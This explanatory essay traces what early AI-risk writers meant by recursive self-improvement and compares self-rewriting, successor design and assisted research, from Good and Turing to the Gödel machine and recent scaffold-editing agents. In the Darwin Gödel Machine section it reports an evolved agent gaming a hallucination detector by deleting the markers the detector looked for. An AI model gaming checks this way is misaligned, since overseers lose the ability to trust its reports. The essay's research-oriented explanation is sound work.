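# What early AI-risk writers meant by "AI improving AI"

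## The argument and the three things "AI improving AI" could mean

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is improvement that makes the improver better at improving. In artificial intelligence, the term refers to the possibility that AI systems will do some or all of the work of improving AI, with each gain helping to produce the next. Writers who expected these gains to come quickly spoke of an intelligence explosion, a phrase from a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. They meant a rapid rise in machine capability, which would follow if each improvement made the next one easier or larger. Many people who worried about AI when its abilities were still very limited thought the danger would begin with this rapid rise.

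Early writers on AI risk, from roughly 1950 to 2015, had almost nothing to observe. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) still described recursively self-improving software as a purely theoretical concept with no working example. So these writers reasoned from general principles about machines that nobody had built, and "AI improving AI" came to mean three different processes: a program rewriting its own code, a system designing a successor, and AI contributing to research that people lead. These are easily confused. For example, a recent Scientific American article credits Good with the idea of a system intelligent enough to rewrite itself, but Good wrote about a machine that designs better machines.

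### The bare argument

The reasoning behind all three is short.

1. Building AI takes intelligence. People have to find algorithms, write programs and work out why experiments fail.
2. AI systems may come to have the intelligence that this work takes.
3. If they do, they can do some of the work of building better AI.
4. Better AI can do more of that work, or do it better, so AI could speed up its own progress.

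The philosopher David Chalmers gave a more careful version in *The Singularity* (2010). He argued that AI would first become about as intelligent as an average human, then more intelligent than any human, then as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He allowed centuries for the first stage and decades for each of the others, and he set aside cases where a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops the process.

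The argument depends mostly on its last stage, where Chalmers relied on what he called a proportionality thesis, that more intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Without proportionate gains, AI could keep improving AI without anything like an explosion. If each generation of AI designs one that is 10 percent more capable, capability grows almost elevenfold after 25 generations (1.1 to the 25th power is about 10.8). If each gain is instead half the one before (10 percent, then 5, then 2.5), the improvements never stop, but the total never gets much past 21 percent above the starting point.

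The calculations also assume that intelligence is a single quantity. Chalmers made this assumption and acknowledged that it was a simplification. Yampolskiy pointed out that, in practice, a change to a general-purpose system may help it in one area and hurt it in another, which makes it hard to say whether the new version is an improvement.

Speed is a separate matter. If AI designers run on the chips they design, and speed doubles with every two years of their work, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, and the third takes six months. At that rate, infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. Chalmers noted that physics rules this out. He also did not count extra speed alone as extra intelligence.

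### Code, weights and scaffold

Source code is the text that programmers write and computers carry out. In much of early AI, the source code contained the method of thinking. A chess program evaluated positions using rules that programmers had written, and they changed its evaluations by editing those rules. For a program like that, "its own code" has a clear meaning. Seed AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for an initial AI built to understand and modify itself, fits this kind of program.

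A neural network's source code, by contrast, specifies a large arrangement of simple arithmetic and a procedure for adjusting it. The network's abilities depend mostly on its weights, the numbers used in that arithmetic, which are set by a training run rather than chosen by a programmer. The run starts with random weights. A program feeds in examples, measures how far the network's output is from the desired output, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, a method called gradient descent. It repeats these steps an enormous number of times.

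The core algorithm of a language model stays short even as the number of weights, which hold the model's knowledge, grows by a factor of many millions. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published microgpt, a program of about 200 lines that trains and runs a small language model. *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026) quotes his comment that the file is the complete algorithm and that everything else is just efficiency. Microgpt has 4,192 weights. The explainer *microgpt demystifying llms* compares this with 1.6 billion for GPT-2, a model from 2019, and hundreds of billions for modern models. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a thesis on such systems, takes as a founding assumption that without weights there is nowhere to write new knowledge.

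A scaffold, which many researchers call a "harness", is ordinary program code that surrounds the model and gives it tools, memory and instructions. People can read and edit a scaffold like any other program. The AI system running inside it can too, and *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, calls this the most concrete form of an AI rewriting itself.

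A network's "own code" could therefore mean its training code, its scaffold, or its weights. Editing the training code doesn't change the running system. Someone has to pay for a new training run, which produces different weights and arguably a different system. Editing the scaffold takes effect at once but leaves the model unchanged. Editing the weights changes the part of the system that holds its abilities, but it is hard to know which of the billions of numbers to change.

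The third kind of edit has only recently become practical at any scale. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, gave a model with 27 billion weights tools for inspecting itself. The model compared its internal activity on maths problems it had got right and wrong, then wrote short programs that altered its own weights, which produce its thinking, without gradient descent. In each round, the researchers kept whichever of eight candidate edits scored best on a test of 500 hidden problems, and the edited model wrote the next round's edits. Over five rounds, accuracy rose modestly, from 73.95 to 76.45 percent on that test and from 76.30 to 77.75 percent on a separate set of problems that played no part in the selection.

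Yampolskiy saw a related puzzle in ordinary programs. If a system replaces most of its source code from one generation to the next, what is the "self" that improves? He suggested setting that question aside and reading RSI as "recursive source-code improvement". For a neural network, that reading covers the short training recipe but not the weights.

### Three processes, five questions

*Self-rewriting* happens when a running system changes the code or structure that produces its own thinking. In *successor design*, one AI system designs and builds a separate, more capable one. In *assisted research*, AI does part of the work of AI research while people set its direction and judge the results. Writers have used RSI to mean all three, and still do. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham 2026) collects definitions from 1965 to 2026 that show this range.

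Five questions distinguish the processes, and present-day surveys already cover most of them. In *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) sort methods by what changes, who produces the change, when it happens and what feedback is used to decide whether to keep it. Chen and colleagues ask who validates the result.

| | Self-rewriting | Successor design | Assisted research |
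|---|---|---|---|
| What changes? | The code or structure behind the running system's own thinking | A separate system comes into being; the designer stays as it was | Whatever the researchers are working on: training code, data, chips, the next model |
| Who changes it? | The system itself | The system, as designer and builder | People and AI, in varying shares |
| Who chooses the goal and judges the result? | The system, or a test that its makers fixed beforehand | The designing system, in the pure case | People |
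| Does the gain feed back into the improver? | Directly, if the edit touches anything the system uses to make edits | Only if the successor takes over the design work | Only if the researchers use the new AI in the next round |
| How long does one loop take? | As long as an edit and a test | As long as it takes to design and build a whole system, including any training run | As long as a research project, with its experiments and human decisions |

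A hypothetical example shows how the columns apply. Suppose a system can keep track of only ten facts at once. On long problems, it forgets the first facts before it reaches the last step, which makes its answers worse.

Under self-rewriting, the system traces the failures to a memory routine in its own program, rewrites the routine to hold forty facts, and restarts. It then has the larger memory when it works on its next flaw.

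In successor design, the system leaves its own program alone. It plans a second system with room for forty facts, builds it and checks that it works. The first system still holds only ten, so if it goes on to design a third, it works under the same limit as before. The process becomes a loop only when the second system takes over the design work.

In assisted research, engineers notice the lost facts. They have the system write test problems and program six possible memory designs. They compare the results, pick the fourth design and put it into next year's version. The system may have done nine tenths of the work, but people decided that memory was the fault worth fixing and that forty facts would be enough.

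All three stories end with a system that holds forty facts, so someone who saw only the finished system could not tell which process had made it.

Real cases also combine features from different columns. In the experiment by Zhang and Li, the model wrote the changes to its own weights, which is self-rewriting on the first two questions, but the researchers chose mathematics as the goal and a fixed test evaluated the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) defines RSI as a system autonomously designing and developing its own successor. It also reports that Claude, the company's model, wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic was adding to its codebase in May 2026, while people still chose most of the goals. That is assisted research in which the machine does a very large share of the work. A large share does not by itself establish a loop, because AI can take a growing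 part in AI development without the gains sustaining one another, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out.

The generation time, in the last row of the table, depends on more than how fast the AI works. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) points out that even superhumanly fast digital researchers would have to wait for their experiments to finish, and that nobody can speed up the manufacture of better chips without limit.

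### Improvement and recursive improvement

Yampolskiy distinguished three levels of change that a program can make to itself. The first is modification without improvement, as when a computer virus scrambles its own code to escape detection but gains no ability. The second is improvement, as when a program tunes its own settings to suit its users. The third is recursive improvement, which requires the system to get "better at getting better". A program that becomes faster doesn't necessarily meet this requirement, because it may be no better at making programs faster.

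His example of the gap is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions and optimizes them to run faster. A programmer can run a compiler on its own source code. The first pass might make it 20 percent faster and the second 3 percent, and after a few more the gains reach zero. The gains stop because the passes make the compiler faster without giving it new methods for speeding up programs, including itself.

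In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) likened this compiler to someone who buys a single bond. A man earns $100,000 a year, buys a bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500. He still earns money at a constant rate, so his total earnings after *t* years go from 100,000*t* to 100,500*t*, a very slightly steeper straight line. Suppose he starts instead with $100,000 in bonds at 5 percent and reinvests 80 percent of the interest. The interest he earns now depends on how much he already has, and his holding grows by 4 percent a year, to 100,000 × 1.04^*t* after *t* years, or about $324,000 after thirty.

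One way to test this is to raise the accumulated product from outside and see whether the pace of progress changes. Yudkowsky ran this test as a thought experiment on Intel, whose engineers use computers to design chips. He guessed that giving them computers ten years out of date would lengthen the usual eighteen months between doublings to nineteen, and that computers ten years ahead would shorten it to seventeen. A commenter objected that engineers have to simulate a new chip before making it, and that 1998 hardware could not simulate a modern one. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link old machines together and pay a little more, though he admitted to only partial knowledge of the business. Both accepted that computers help to make computers, but they disagreed about how much. For contrast, Yudkowsky imagined engineers who are themselves software running on Intel's chips. Chips six doublings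 ahead would make those engineers work 64 times faster.

The answer also depends on what counts as part of the improver. The entry *recursive self improvement* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, classes human progress as non-recursive self-improvement, because each generation inherits more knowledge but the same brain. If libraries and instruments count as part of the improver, science begins to look recursive.

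Even a real loop need not accelerate. In the comments on his essay, Yudkowsky granted that a process folded in on itself can "bottleneck for a billion years" if its output is flat. Yampolskiy used a stricter definition, reserving the name RSI for systems whose improvements become more substantial over time. If recursion only requires improvement that makes the improver better at improving, then a loop with shrinking gains is still recursive, but it is weak and may or may not lead to an explosion.

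*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), which covers systems that learn while in use, offers a criterion: whether a change that the system keeps alters how the next improvement is made. The forty-fact memory meets this criterion if lost facts were harming the system's design work, but not if they were harming only its chess. Zhang and Li's self-editing model meets it in a weak sense, because each edited model writes the next edit. But the hidden test rewarded skill at mathematics rather than skill at editing weights, and the gains in successive rounds were 1.20, 0.50, 0.10, 0.70 and 0 points. These gains show that the model got better at mathematics, but they don't suggest that it got better at improving itself.

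## A program that rewrites its own code

The idea of a program that rewrites itself entered the discussion as a reply to critics who held that a machine could never be the subject of its own thought. The mathematician Alan Turing answered in 1950 that a machine could help to make up its own programs and predict the effect of changing its own structure. It could also observe the results of its behaviour and modify its programs to serve some purpose better. He called these "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams". In that passage he gave no warning and did not describe a point after which progress would run away. Yampolskiy begins his history of self-improving software with another of Turing's proposals from the same year, to simulate a child's mind and then educate it. The reply to the critics is a closer precedent, because in the child-mind proposal people do the educating.

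Good (1951), in *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, wrote that a machine would probably pass from man's intellectual inferior to his superior if it could "do its own programming". At the time, people wrote out the instructions for each calculation by hand. Good's phrase could mean that a machine takes over this work or that it rewrites the program that does its thinking, which are very different achievements.

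Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, was more specific in a September 1966 passage that Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints. He wrote that a program would need at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solves problems, and some ability to recognize an improvement, before it could improve itself substantially. With a model of its own workings, it could apply its problem-solving power to itself. The programs of 1966 could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. Minsky expected a rapid evolutionary process to begin once people had devised programs with "a genuine capacity for self-improvement", and he left open whether people could keep control of the resulting machines. In a further sentence, which Yampolskiy quotes, Minsky called this point a threshold and wrote that "once it is crossed the world will not be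 the same", though he admitted that it was hard to judge how far away it was.

Minsky gave no test to distinguish a genuine capacity from the limited one that programs already had. His two conditions are still a good guide to later designs, because those designs tended to meet one condition much better than the other.

Steve Omohundro, whose company Self-Aware Systems was trying to build a self-improving AI, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) that almost any advanced AI would end up improving itself, whatever its makers had planned. He reasoned that a goal-driven system compares the actions open to it and takes the one most likely to lead to its goal. Improving itself is one of those actions, and it helps with every later decision, so a sufficiently advanced system would choose it.

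In a talk that November, Omohundro said a self-improving system contains models of its own program, its programming language, its hardware and the logic it reasons with. It writes its own code, monitors the code as it runs, reasons about possible changes, and can change every aspect of itself.

Omohundro's argument explains why a system would rewrite its own code, but not how it would be able to. His most detailed software example is also modest, since it would make a program faster without changing how it reasons. Computers have a small, fast cache and a larger main memory, and can move only a limited amount of data between them at a time. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) suggested that a self-improving system would keep its data compressed in main memory and unpack it in the cache, an optimization too complicated for human programmers to bother with. He also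 applied his argument to AI systems of every design, including neural networks, but did not explain in the talk how a neural network would find the part of itself that needed changing.

### Seed AI

Yudkowsky (2002) had asked five years earlier how much a program would have to understand before it could do this. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* describes programmers who first build crude parts that work together as a complete but feeble mind. Whatever intelligence this mind shows then helps to refine the parts. At first the AI would work on small pieces of itself, using simple performance measures that the programmers supply.

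To explain what would be new about a program that rewrites its own code, Yudkowsky divided any improving process into an improver and a content base, the material the improver works on. In human culture, the improver is the brain and the content base is knowledge. Knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, so it can grow exponentially while the brain stays the same. Yudkowsky called such a process weakly self-improving. Biological evolution is another example, with natural selection as the improver and genes as the content base. In a strongly self-improving process, changes to the content base make the improver itself more intelligent.

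The difference is easier to see in symbols. Let *K* be the stock of knowledge and *c* the skill with which the improver adds to it, and suppose that *K* grows at the rate *c* × *K*. If *c* stays at 5 percent a year, *K* doubles about every 14 years. This is weak self-improvement, however large *K* becomes. If *c* starts at 5 percent and rises in proportion to *K*, the first doubling takes 10 years, the second 5 and the third 2.5. Nothing guarantees that *c* would rise in proportion, and Yudkowsky declined to predict any particular curve. He pointed out that a seed AI would start with very little intelligence, so its early progress could be slower than exponential, and that nobody could assume its later progress would be no faster than exponential.

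He also expected the feedback to develop one component at a time. Once the AI has improved a component, that component's design depends partly on the AI's intelligence, so if the AI later becomes more intelligent, it may be able to improve the component again. If the AI had improved only a few components, this second round of gains would be small compared with what the programmers were achieving by hand.

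How much the AI could improve itself would depend on how well it understood its own code. Yudkowsky distinguished four levels of this understanding. The right-hand column of the table applies them to the earlier hypothetical system that can keep track of only ten facts.

| Level | What the AI can do with its code | What it could do about the ten-fact memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Change the code but leave the method alone, as an optimizing compiler does | Make the memory routine faster, though it still loses the eleventh fact |
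| 2 | Swap one method for another, guided by a simple idea of what the code is for | Store the ten facts in a different structure that serves the same purpose |
| 3 | Connect a measure of useful thinking, such as how quickly an idea comes up, to a particular algorithm, and so invent and test new algorithms | Trace the failures on long problems to the routine and try out replacements, some of them worse |
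| 4 | Follow a continuous line from what intelligence is, through its own thinking, down to the source code | Work out what a larger memory would do for its reasoning as a whole, design a new kind and fit it in |

Yudkowsky thought that the AI of 2002 couldn't reach even level 2 if it had to work out the purpose of the code for itself. He also warned that an AI able to invent algorithms, at levels 3 and 4, might not invent better ones than its programmers already had. An AI that started with little intelligence would stay at level 1 permanently.

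Yudkowsky thought an AI might climb these levels sooner than its general intelligence would suggest. People did not evolve to write programs, and he compared a human programmer to a blind painter who has no visual cortex and paints one pixel at a time. Programmers could give an AI something like a sense for code, which would pick out structure in a program as directly as eyesight picks out shapes. The AI might then outdo people at programming while still behind them elsewhere.

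Later summaries simplified the idea of seed AI. The wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site where Yudkowsky published much of his work, describes a program that rewrites its own source code without human intervention and improves from minimal intelligence to human level or beyond. In the 2002 account, human programmers dominate the early stages, and recursive self-improvement is a result of building an intelligent system rather than an easy way to get one. Yudkowsky wrote that developers could not rely on "exponential bootstrapping from an unintelligent core".

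By 2008, Yudkowsky was describing the process as "rewriting your own source code in RAM", a phrase Lermen quotes in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*. RAM is the working memory that holds a program while it runs, so the system he described would change itself in place, without building a new version and waiting for it. His example was an AI that sets out to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories.

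Two readers of his essay saw problems with this. One objected that nobody can replace parts of running software unless the software is trivial, and other readers answered that telephone switches can be upgraded while they run. Hal Finney, a professional programmer, asked what "better" would mean, since a new memory algorithm might store well but retrieve badly, or give finer answers more slowly. Yudkowsky replied that a sophisticated AI could judge the trade-off because it would know why remembering things is useful and which of its other tasks depend on memory. He conceded that without such insight, the AI would find it harder to rewrite itself and human programmers would probably continue to drive its development. His answer to Finney therefore assumed that an AI meeting Minsky's first condition, having a good model of itself, could also meet the second, recognizing an improvement.

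### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher in Switzerland and Germany, designed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites a piece of its own code only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. He described it as the first mathematically rigorous design for a fully self-referential problem solver.

1. The machine starts with an initial program that works on some task in any ordinary way. Part of this program is a proof searcher, which runs alongside the rest.
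2. Its makers state a utility function, a rule that puts a number on how well things go. An example is the total reward that the machine will collect before its time runs out.
3. They also write axioms, which are statements that the machine takes as given. The axioms describe the utility function, the hardware and the entire initial program, so the machine can reason about its own code in the way a mathematician reasons about numbers.
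4. The searcher works through possible proofs. It is looking for a proof that the expected utility of switching to some new code now is greater than the expected utility of keeping the present code and continuing to search.
5. When it finds one, the machine makes the switch. The new code can replace any part of the old, including the proof searcher.

A rewrite that would improve the program can still fail the comparison in step 4, because keeping the present code includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. To expand its memory from ten facts to forty, the machine would have to prove that the change will raise its expected utility over its remaining lifetime on this hardware, after accounting for the time the change takes and whatever else the search might have found.

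Step 5 makes the design fully recursive, since the part that looks for improvements can itself be improved. Yudkowsky accepted in 2008 that this was the kind of recursion he meant, but he thought the problem was harder than Schmidhuber supposed.

The most obvious problem is the amount of computation the search requires. Yampolskiy classes the Gödel machine as a variant of a brute-force method that considers every possible program up to some length and selects one that provably brings an improvement. The method will find a better program if one exists within the limit, but no computer could carry it out. There are 2^800 possible strings of just 100 eight-bit characters, a number with 241 digits.

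Logic also sets limits. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, such as being very intelligent. A Gödel machine can work within this limit because it needs a proof only about the program it adopts and can skip the ones it can't decide. Löb's theorem is a bigger problem, because it implies that a consistent formal system of the relevant strength can't prove that everything it proves is true. To replace its proof searcher with one that uses the same axioms, the machine may need to prove that everything the new searcher proves is true. Yampolskiy also describes a procrastination paradox, in which a machine can keep putting off a change because making it a moment later would be just as good, and so never make it.

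Der Spiegel (2026) reports that such proofs remain extremely difficult to construct in practice. Better theorem-proving software would help, but a proof also needs premises, and nobody has a set of axioms about the world that imply a larger memory will make a program better at diagnosing illness or running a company. People find out whether such a change helps by trying it.

### EURISKO and the self-applied optimizer

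Douglas Lenat had already experimented with self-rewriting. His program AM explored mathematics by altering short pieces of code in the programming language LISP, each of which represented a mathematical concept. Lenat later concluded that AM had succeeded because LISP is so closely related to mathematics that a small change to the code often produced another meaningful concept. He then tried to have a program discover new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guide a search, and found this much harder.

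The result was EURISKO, which Lenat built around 1980. Its heuristics were rules for what to try, such as "investigate extreme cases". Some of them suggested new heuristics and could operate on any heuristic in the program, including one another. In this way, EURISKO went from investigating extreme cases to investigating cases close to the extremes. According to Lenat, most of the conceptual work went into finding a way to write the heuristics so that they could modify themselves, usually without breaking.

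EURISKO designed computer chips. It also designed a fleet that won a championship in the war game Traveller, although the program had never played a human before. Its changes to its own rules then stopped leading to further useful changes, even though Lenat removed bad heuristics by hand.

EURISKO could modify the rules by which it modified its rules, as theorists of self-rewriting had asked, but it did not produce an intelligence explosion, so that structure is not sufficient for one. Yudkowsky thought the program lacked insight, because its changes to itself were either blind or the product of simple procedures, and neither gets far in a large space of possible programs. Lenat thought it lacked knowledge, and he spent the following decades on Cyc, a project to enter common-sense facts into a computer by hand. The evidence can't settle this disagreement, because Lenat did not release EURISKO's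 source code and hardly anybody reused its design. Yudkowsky also noted that the reported results were controversial and may have been mildly exaggerated.

A compiler that optimizes itself soon stops improving because a faster compiler still makes the same changes to any program. In Yampolskiy's example, its gains fell from 20 percent to 3 and then to nothing. In 2008, Yudkowsky worked through an exception, in which the compiler has a time limit and never finishes searching for optimizations. A faster version gets through more of the search, so it finds new ones. If a compiler that is 20 percent faster finds 20 percent more optimization, the total gain rises from 20 percent to 24, then to 24.8, and never passes 25, because each increase is a fifth of the one before and the series 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + ... adds up to 1.25.

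Whether the gains continue depends on how much further improvement each improvement causes. Yudkowsky called this quantity *k*, by analogy with a nuclear chain reaction, where *k* is the number of further fissions each fission causes. In the compiler example, *k* is 0.2. If *k* stays fixed at any value below 1, the gains shrink toward zero. These numbers, like Yampolskiy's, are illustrations rather than measurements.

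J. S. Hall raised a doubt that applies to much more capable systems. Even if people could eventually build an AI equal to themselves, and that AI could build another at the same level, it wouldn't follow that either the people or the AI could keep building better ones without limit. Hall called the capacity to improve without limit "universality", and he left open the possibility that human intelligence doesn't quite have it. If so, a program could match its makers in every respect and still stall as EURISKO did.

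### Programs that cannot read themselves

A self-rewriting system also has to understand what it is rewriting. Yampolskiy observed that a squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works. Similarly, the simplest system that could improve itself may be too complex to understand itself. Even a program that fully understands itself at first may lose that understanding as it improves, if understanding a system takes exponentially more intelligence as the system grows. Yampolskiy called this the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

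He added a version about memory, in which a program that holds a complete simulation of itself needs all of its memory for the simulation and has none left to record the result. But this rules out only a complete simulation. Programmers routinely improve software that nobody could hold in mind as a whole, because they can work on one part and rely on a short description of what the others do.

The same paper also makes the stronger claim that intentional RSI is contradictory. If a program that can't solve a problem rewrites itself and then solves it, the paper argues, the rewriting was a step in the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along. But by the same reasoning, nobody could learn to read, since a child who learns was "able" to read beforehand. The argument conflates what a system can do now with what it could do after a change, and RSI is about the difference between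 the two.

People have had access to their own source code, in the form of DNA, for decades, but Yampolskiy pointed out that they still don't understand how it produces their intelligence. So access to the code is a much weaker condition than the understanding that Minsky, Omohundro and Yudkowsky each required.

The AI these writers imagined could more easily have understood the code it had access to, because programmers would have written the thinking parts on purpose, in a language made for reading. A neural network's abilities are in its weights, with no such text to read. Lermen gives the example of an AI whose working memory is too small for research. In Yudkowsky's picture, the AI notices the problem and edits its memory directly. A present-day model might also notice the problem, but it wouldn't thereby know how to enlarge its memory, because its own network is a black box to it, much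 as it is to a human researcher. Lermen concludes that RSI in the 2008 sense is not what AI companies are now pursuing, though automated researchers may eventually discover designs that are easier to read.

Zhang and Li's experiment shows that a model can improve itself by writing edits to its own weights. But the gains were small, and the researchers needed a test to pick out the good edits. On Yudkowsky's scale, the model had some of level 3, the ability to invent changes and try them, but lacked the continuous understanding of level 4.

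### Rewriting the scaffold

Recent self-rewriting systems get around the difficulty by editing the scaffold, the part that a model can read. The Self-Taught Optimizer, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues built in 2023, began with a short program called an improver. Given a program and a way to score it, the improver asked a language model for several better versions, scored them and returned the best. The researchers then gave the improver its own code to improve. Its score was how well the programs it produced did on other tasks, so a higher score meant it had become better at improving programs.

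Whether the improvers got better or worse depended on the language model they used, which the process could not change. With GPT-4, they got better over successive rounds. GPT-4 proposed well-known search methods, such as keeping a population of candidate programs and combining the best of them. The final improver also did better than the original on tasks not used in the process. On one of these, a problem about dividing a network in two, its solutions scored 74.2 percent, compared with 58.7 percent for the original improver's. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the average improver got worse from round to round.

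The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, by Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues, applied the idea to whole coding agents. It keeps Schmidhuber's aim of a program that rewrites itself but replaces the proof with a test. It starts with one agent, made of a language model and a simple scaffold, and archives every working descendant. In each round the system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have produced few offspring. A model examines the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes a change. The parent then edits its own code to make the change, and the system tests the resulting child on programming problems.

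After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the problems it was given from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in published software. The first agent had solved 20 percent. On Polyglot, a test covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had given themselves more precise tools for viewing and editing files, and had learned to produce several solutions and choose among them.

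There is some evidence that the gains made later agents better at editing agents. When the researchers had the original agent make all the edits, instead of letting each new agent edit itself, the results were worse. The test also measured programming skill, which the editing requires, whereas Zhang and Li's experiment tested mathematics.

The test again raised Finney's question of what "better" means. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to evolve agents that would stop making up the output of tools they had never run. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers' detector looked for. The Darwin Gödel Machine accepts whatever scores well, but a Gödel machine could have accepted this change only if its makers had stated the wrong utility function.

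A later variant, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (also from 2025 and partly Schmidhuber's work), is based on the finding that an agent's score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be. It therefore chooses parents by their descendants' results, which is closer to selecting for the ability to improve. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people had fixed the procedure that proposes changes. The "hyperagents" variant, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2026, puts that procedure in the code the agent may rewrite, so the method of improvement can change too.

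All of these systems edit the scaffold and leave the underlying model unchanged. In Yudkowsky's terms, they fall somewhere between weak and strong self-improvement, because part of the improver gets better while the part that holds most of its intelligence stays constant. The scaffold can also be moved easily to another model. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper reports that a different company's language model also performed better with the scaffold that the system's best agent had written for itself.

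## A system that designs its successor

A program that edits only its scaffold still depends on a model that someone else trained. To get a better model, a system has to plan a new one, train it and test it. This is successor design, which Good had in mind when he predicted an intelligence explosion.

*Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), which comes from a December 1958 lecture at an IBM laboratory, reviewed attempts to build machines modelled on the brain. Near the end, Good imagined that people had designed a "good enough" machine, perhaps at a cost of $100 million, and put it to work designing an even better one. He thought an "explosion" would then clearly occur. Machines would take over every problem in science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. Good did not know whether this would lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race.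 He thought the outcome would depend on how the machines handled the problem, and that people should therefore give them the aim of serving human beings.

He also guessed that no artificial brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size", so people would go very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many. He therefore favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, hoping this would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

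Eight pages earlier in the lecture, Good described a machine that improves how it learns, which is much closer to what later writers meant by recursion. He defined learning as changing a procedure in the light of experience so that it tends to improve. Learning of type II, as he called it, changes the procedure that makes those changes, and he allowed for further types above it. He also suggested that an automaton might reward itself for finding a better way to classify its experiences. But he did not connect these ideas to the explosion, which he attributed to one machine designing another.

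In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

The argument depends on Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine. A machine that is better than everyone at mathematics and programming but not at designing machines doesn't meet that definition, and the argument doesn't establish whether such a machine would start an intelligence explosion. Good also compared the machine with any one person, but machines usually come from large groups building on decades of earlier work. A machine could be better than the best individual designer and still be worse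 than the whole field, unless people could afford to run many copies of it.

Neither passage describes a machine editing itself. Good did mention self-improvement just after the 1965 passage, where he recalled a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He answered that such a machine could gradually improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment, which is closer to buying a bigger computer than to rewriting a program. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network that would learn from reward and punishment, much as a child does. Most of its knowledge would therefore have been stored in the strengths of its connections, not in a readable program that it could rewrite.

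Good assumed that going beyond human intelligence would be cheap. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that building such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that one costing twice as much would be ultraintelligent. He gave no evidence for this figure.

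### Machines that build more complicated machines

Good took it for granted that a machine could produce something better than itself. The mathematician John von Neumann had given a reason to doubt this in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966). He pointed out that a machine that builds another must contain a complete description of it and rules for assembling it, so the builder seems bound to be the more complicated of the two. A line of machines building machines should therefore get simpler with every generation, yet living things have descended from much simpler ancestors.

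In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann (1948) had already worked out a design that avoids this decline. The design treats a machine and its description as separate objects.

1. A constructor reads the description of any machine, collects parts from its surroundings and builds that machine.
2. A copier duplicates any description it receives.
3. A controller makes the constructor build the machine, makes the copier duplicate the description, puts the copy inside the new machine and releases it.
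4. Someone gives these three parts, joined together, a description of all three. They then build a second set and equip it with its own copy of the description.

The copier duplicates the description after the constructor has used it, so the description doesn't have to include a description of itself, which would have to include another, and so on forever. If the description also covers another device, the offspring will make that device too. An accidental change in that part of the description alters the device, but the offspring can still reproduce and pass the change on.

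Von Neumann concluded that there is a critical size, probably millions of parts, below which machines can make only simpler machines. Above it, the process can become "explosive" if arranged properly, with each machine producing others more complex and more capable than itself. He admitted he couldn't yet define complexity precisely. Good's critical size was instead the size at which an artificial brain starts to be useful.

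Von Neumann's result removes one objection to successor design, since it shows that logic doesn't prevent a machine from building something more complicated than itself. But the constructor only follows the description it has. In von Neumann's examples, new descriptions come from accidents, so the lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* present his threshold as a requirement for evolution through inherited variation. I. J. Good needed a machine that could write a better description on purpose. For software, the part that von Neumann solved is now trivial because any computer can copy a file, and nearly all the difficulty is in working out what the file should contain.

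### Chalmers's argument, step by step

Good made his argument in two sentences. In 2010, Chalmers set it out in steps so that a critic would have to say which one fails. He called the three stages of his argument AI (human level), AI+ (above any human) and AI++ (far above any human).

1. AI will eventually exist.
2. Once it does, AI+ will follow.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow.
4. So AI++ will eventually exist.

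He gave two main reasons for believing the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

The second premise depends on how people reach AI. Chalmers argued that they would soon get to AI+ if they had used an "extendible" method, one they could easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible, because beyond a certain point a more accurate emulation is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is, since people can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Chalmers doubted that anyone would create AI by writing its program directly, the route best suited to self-rewriting.

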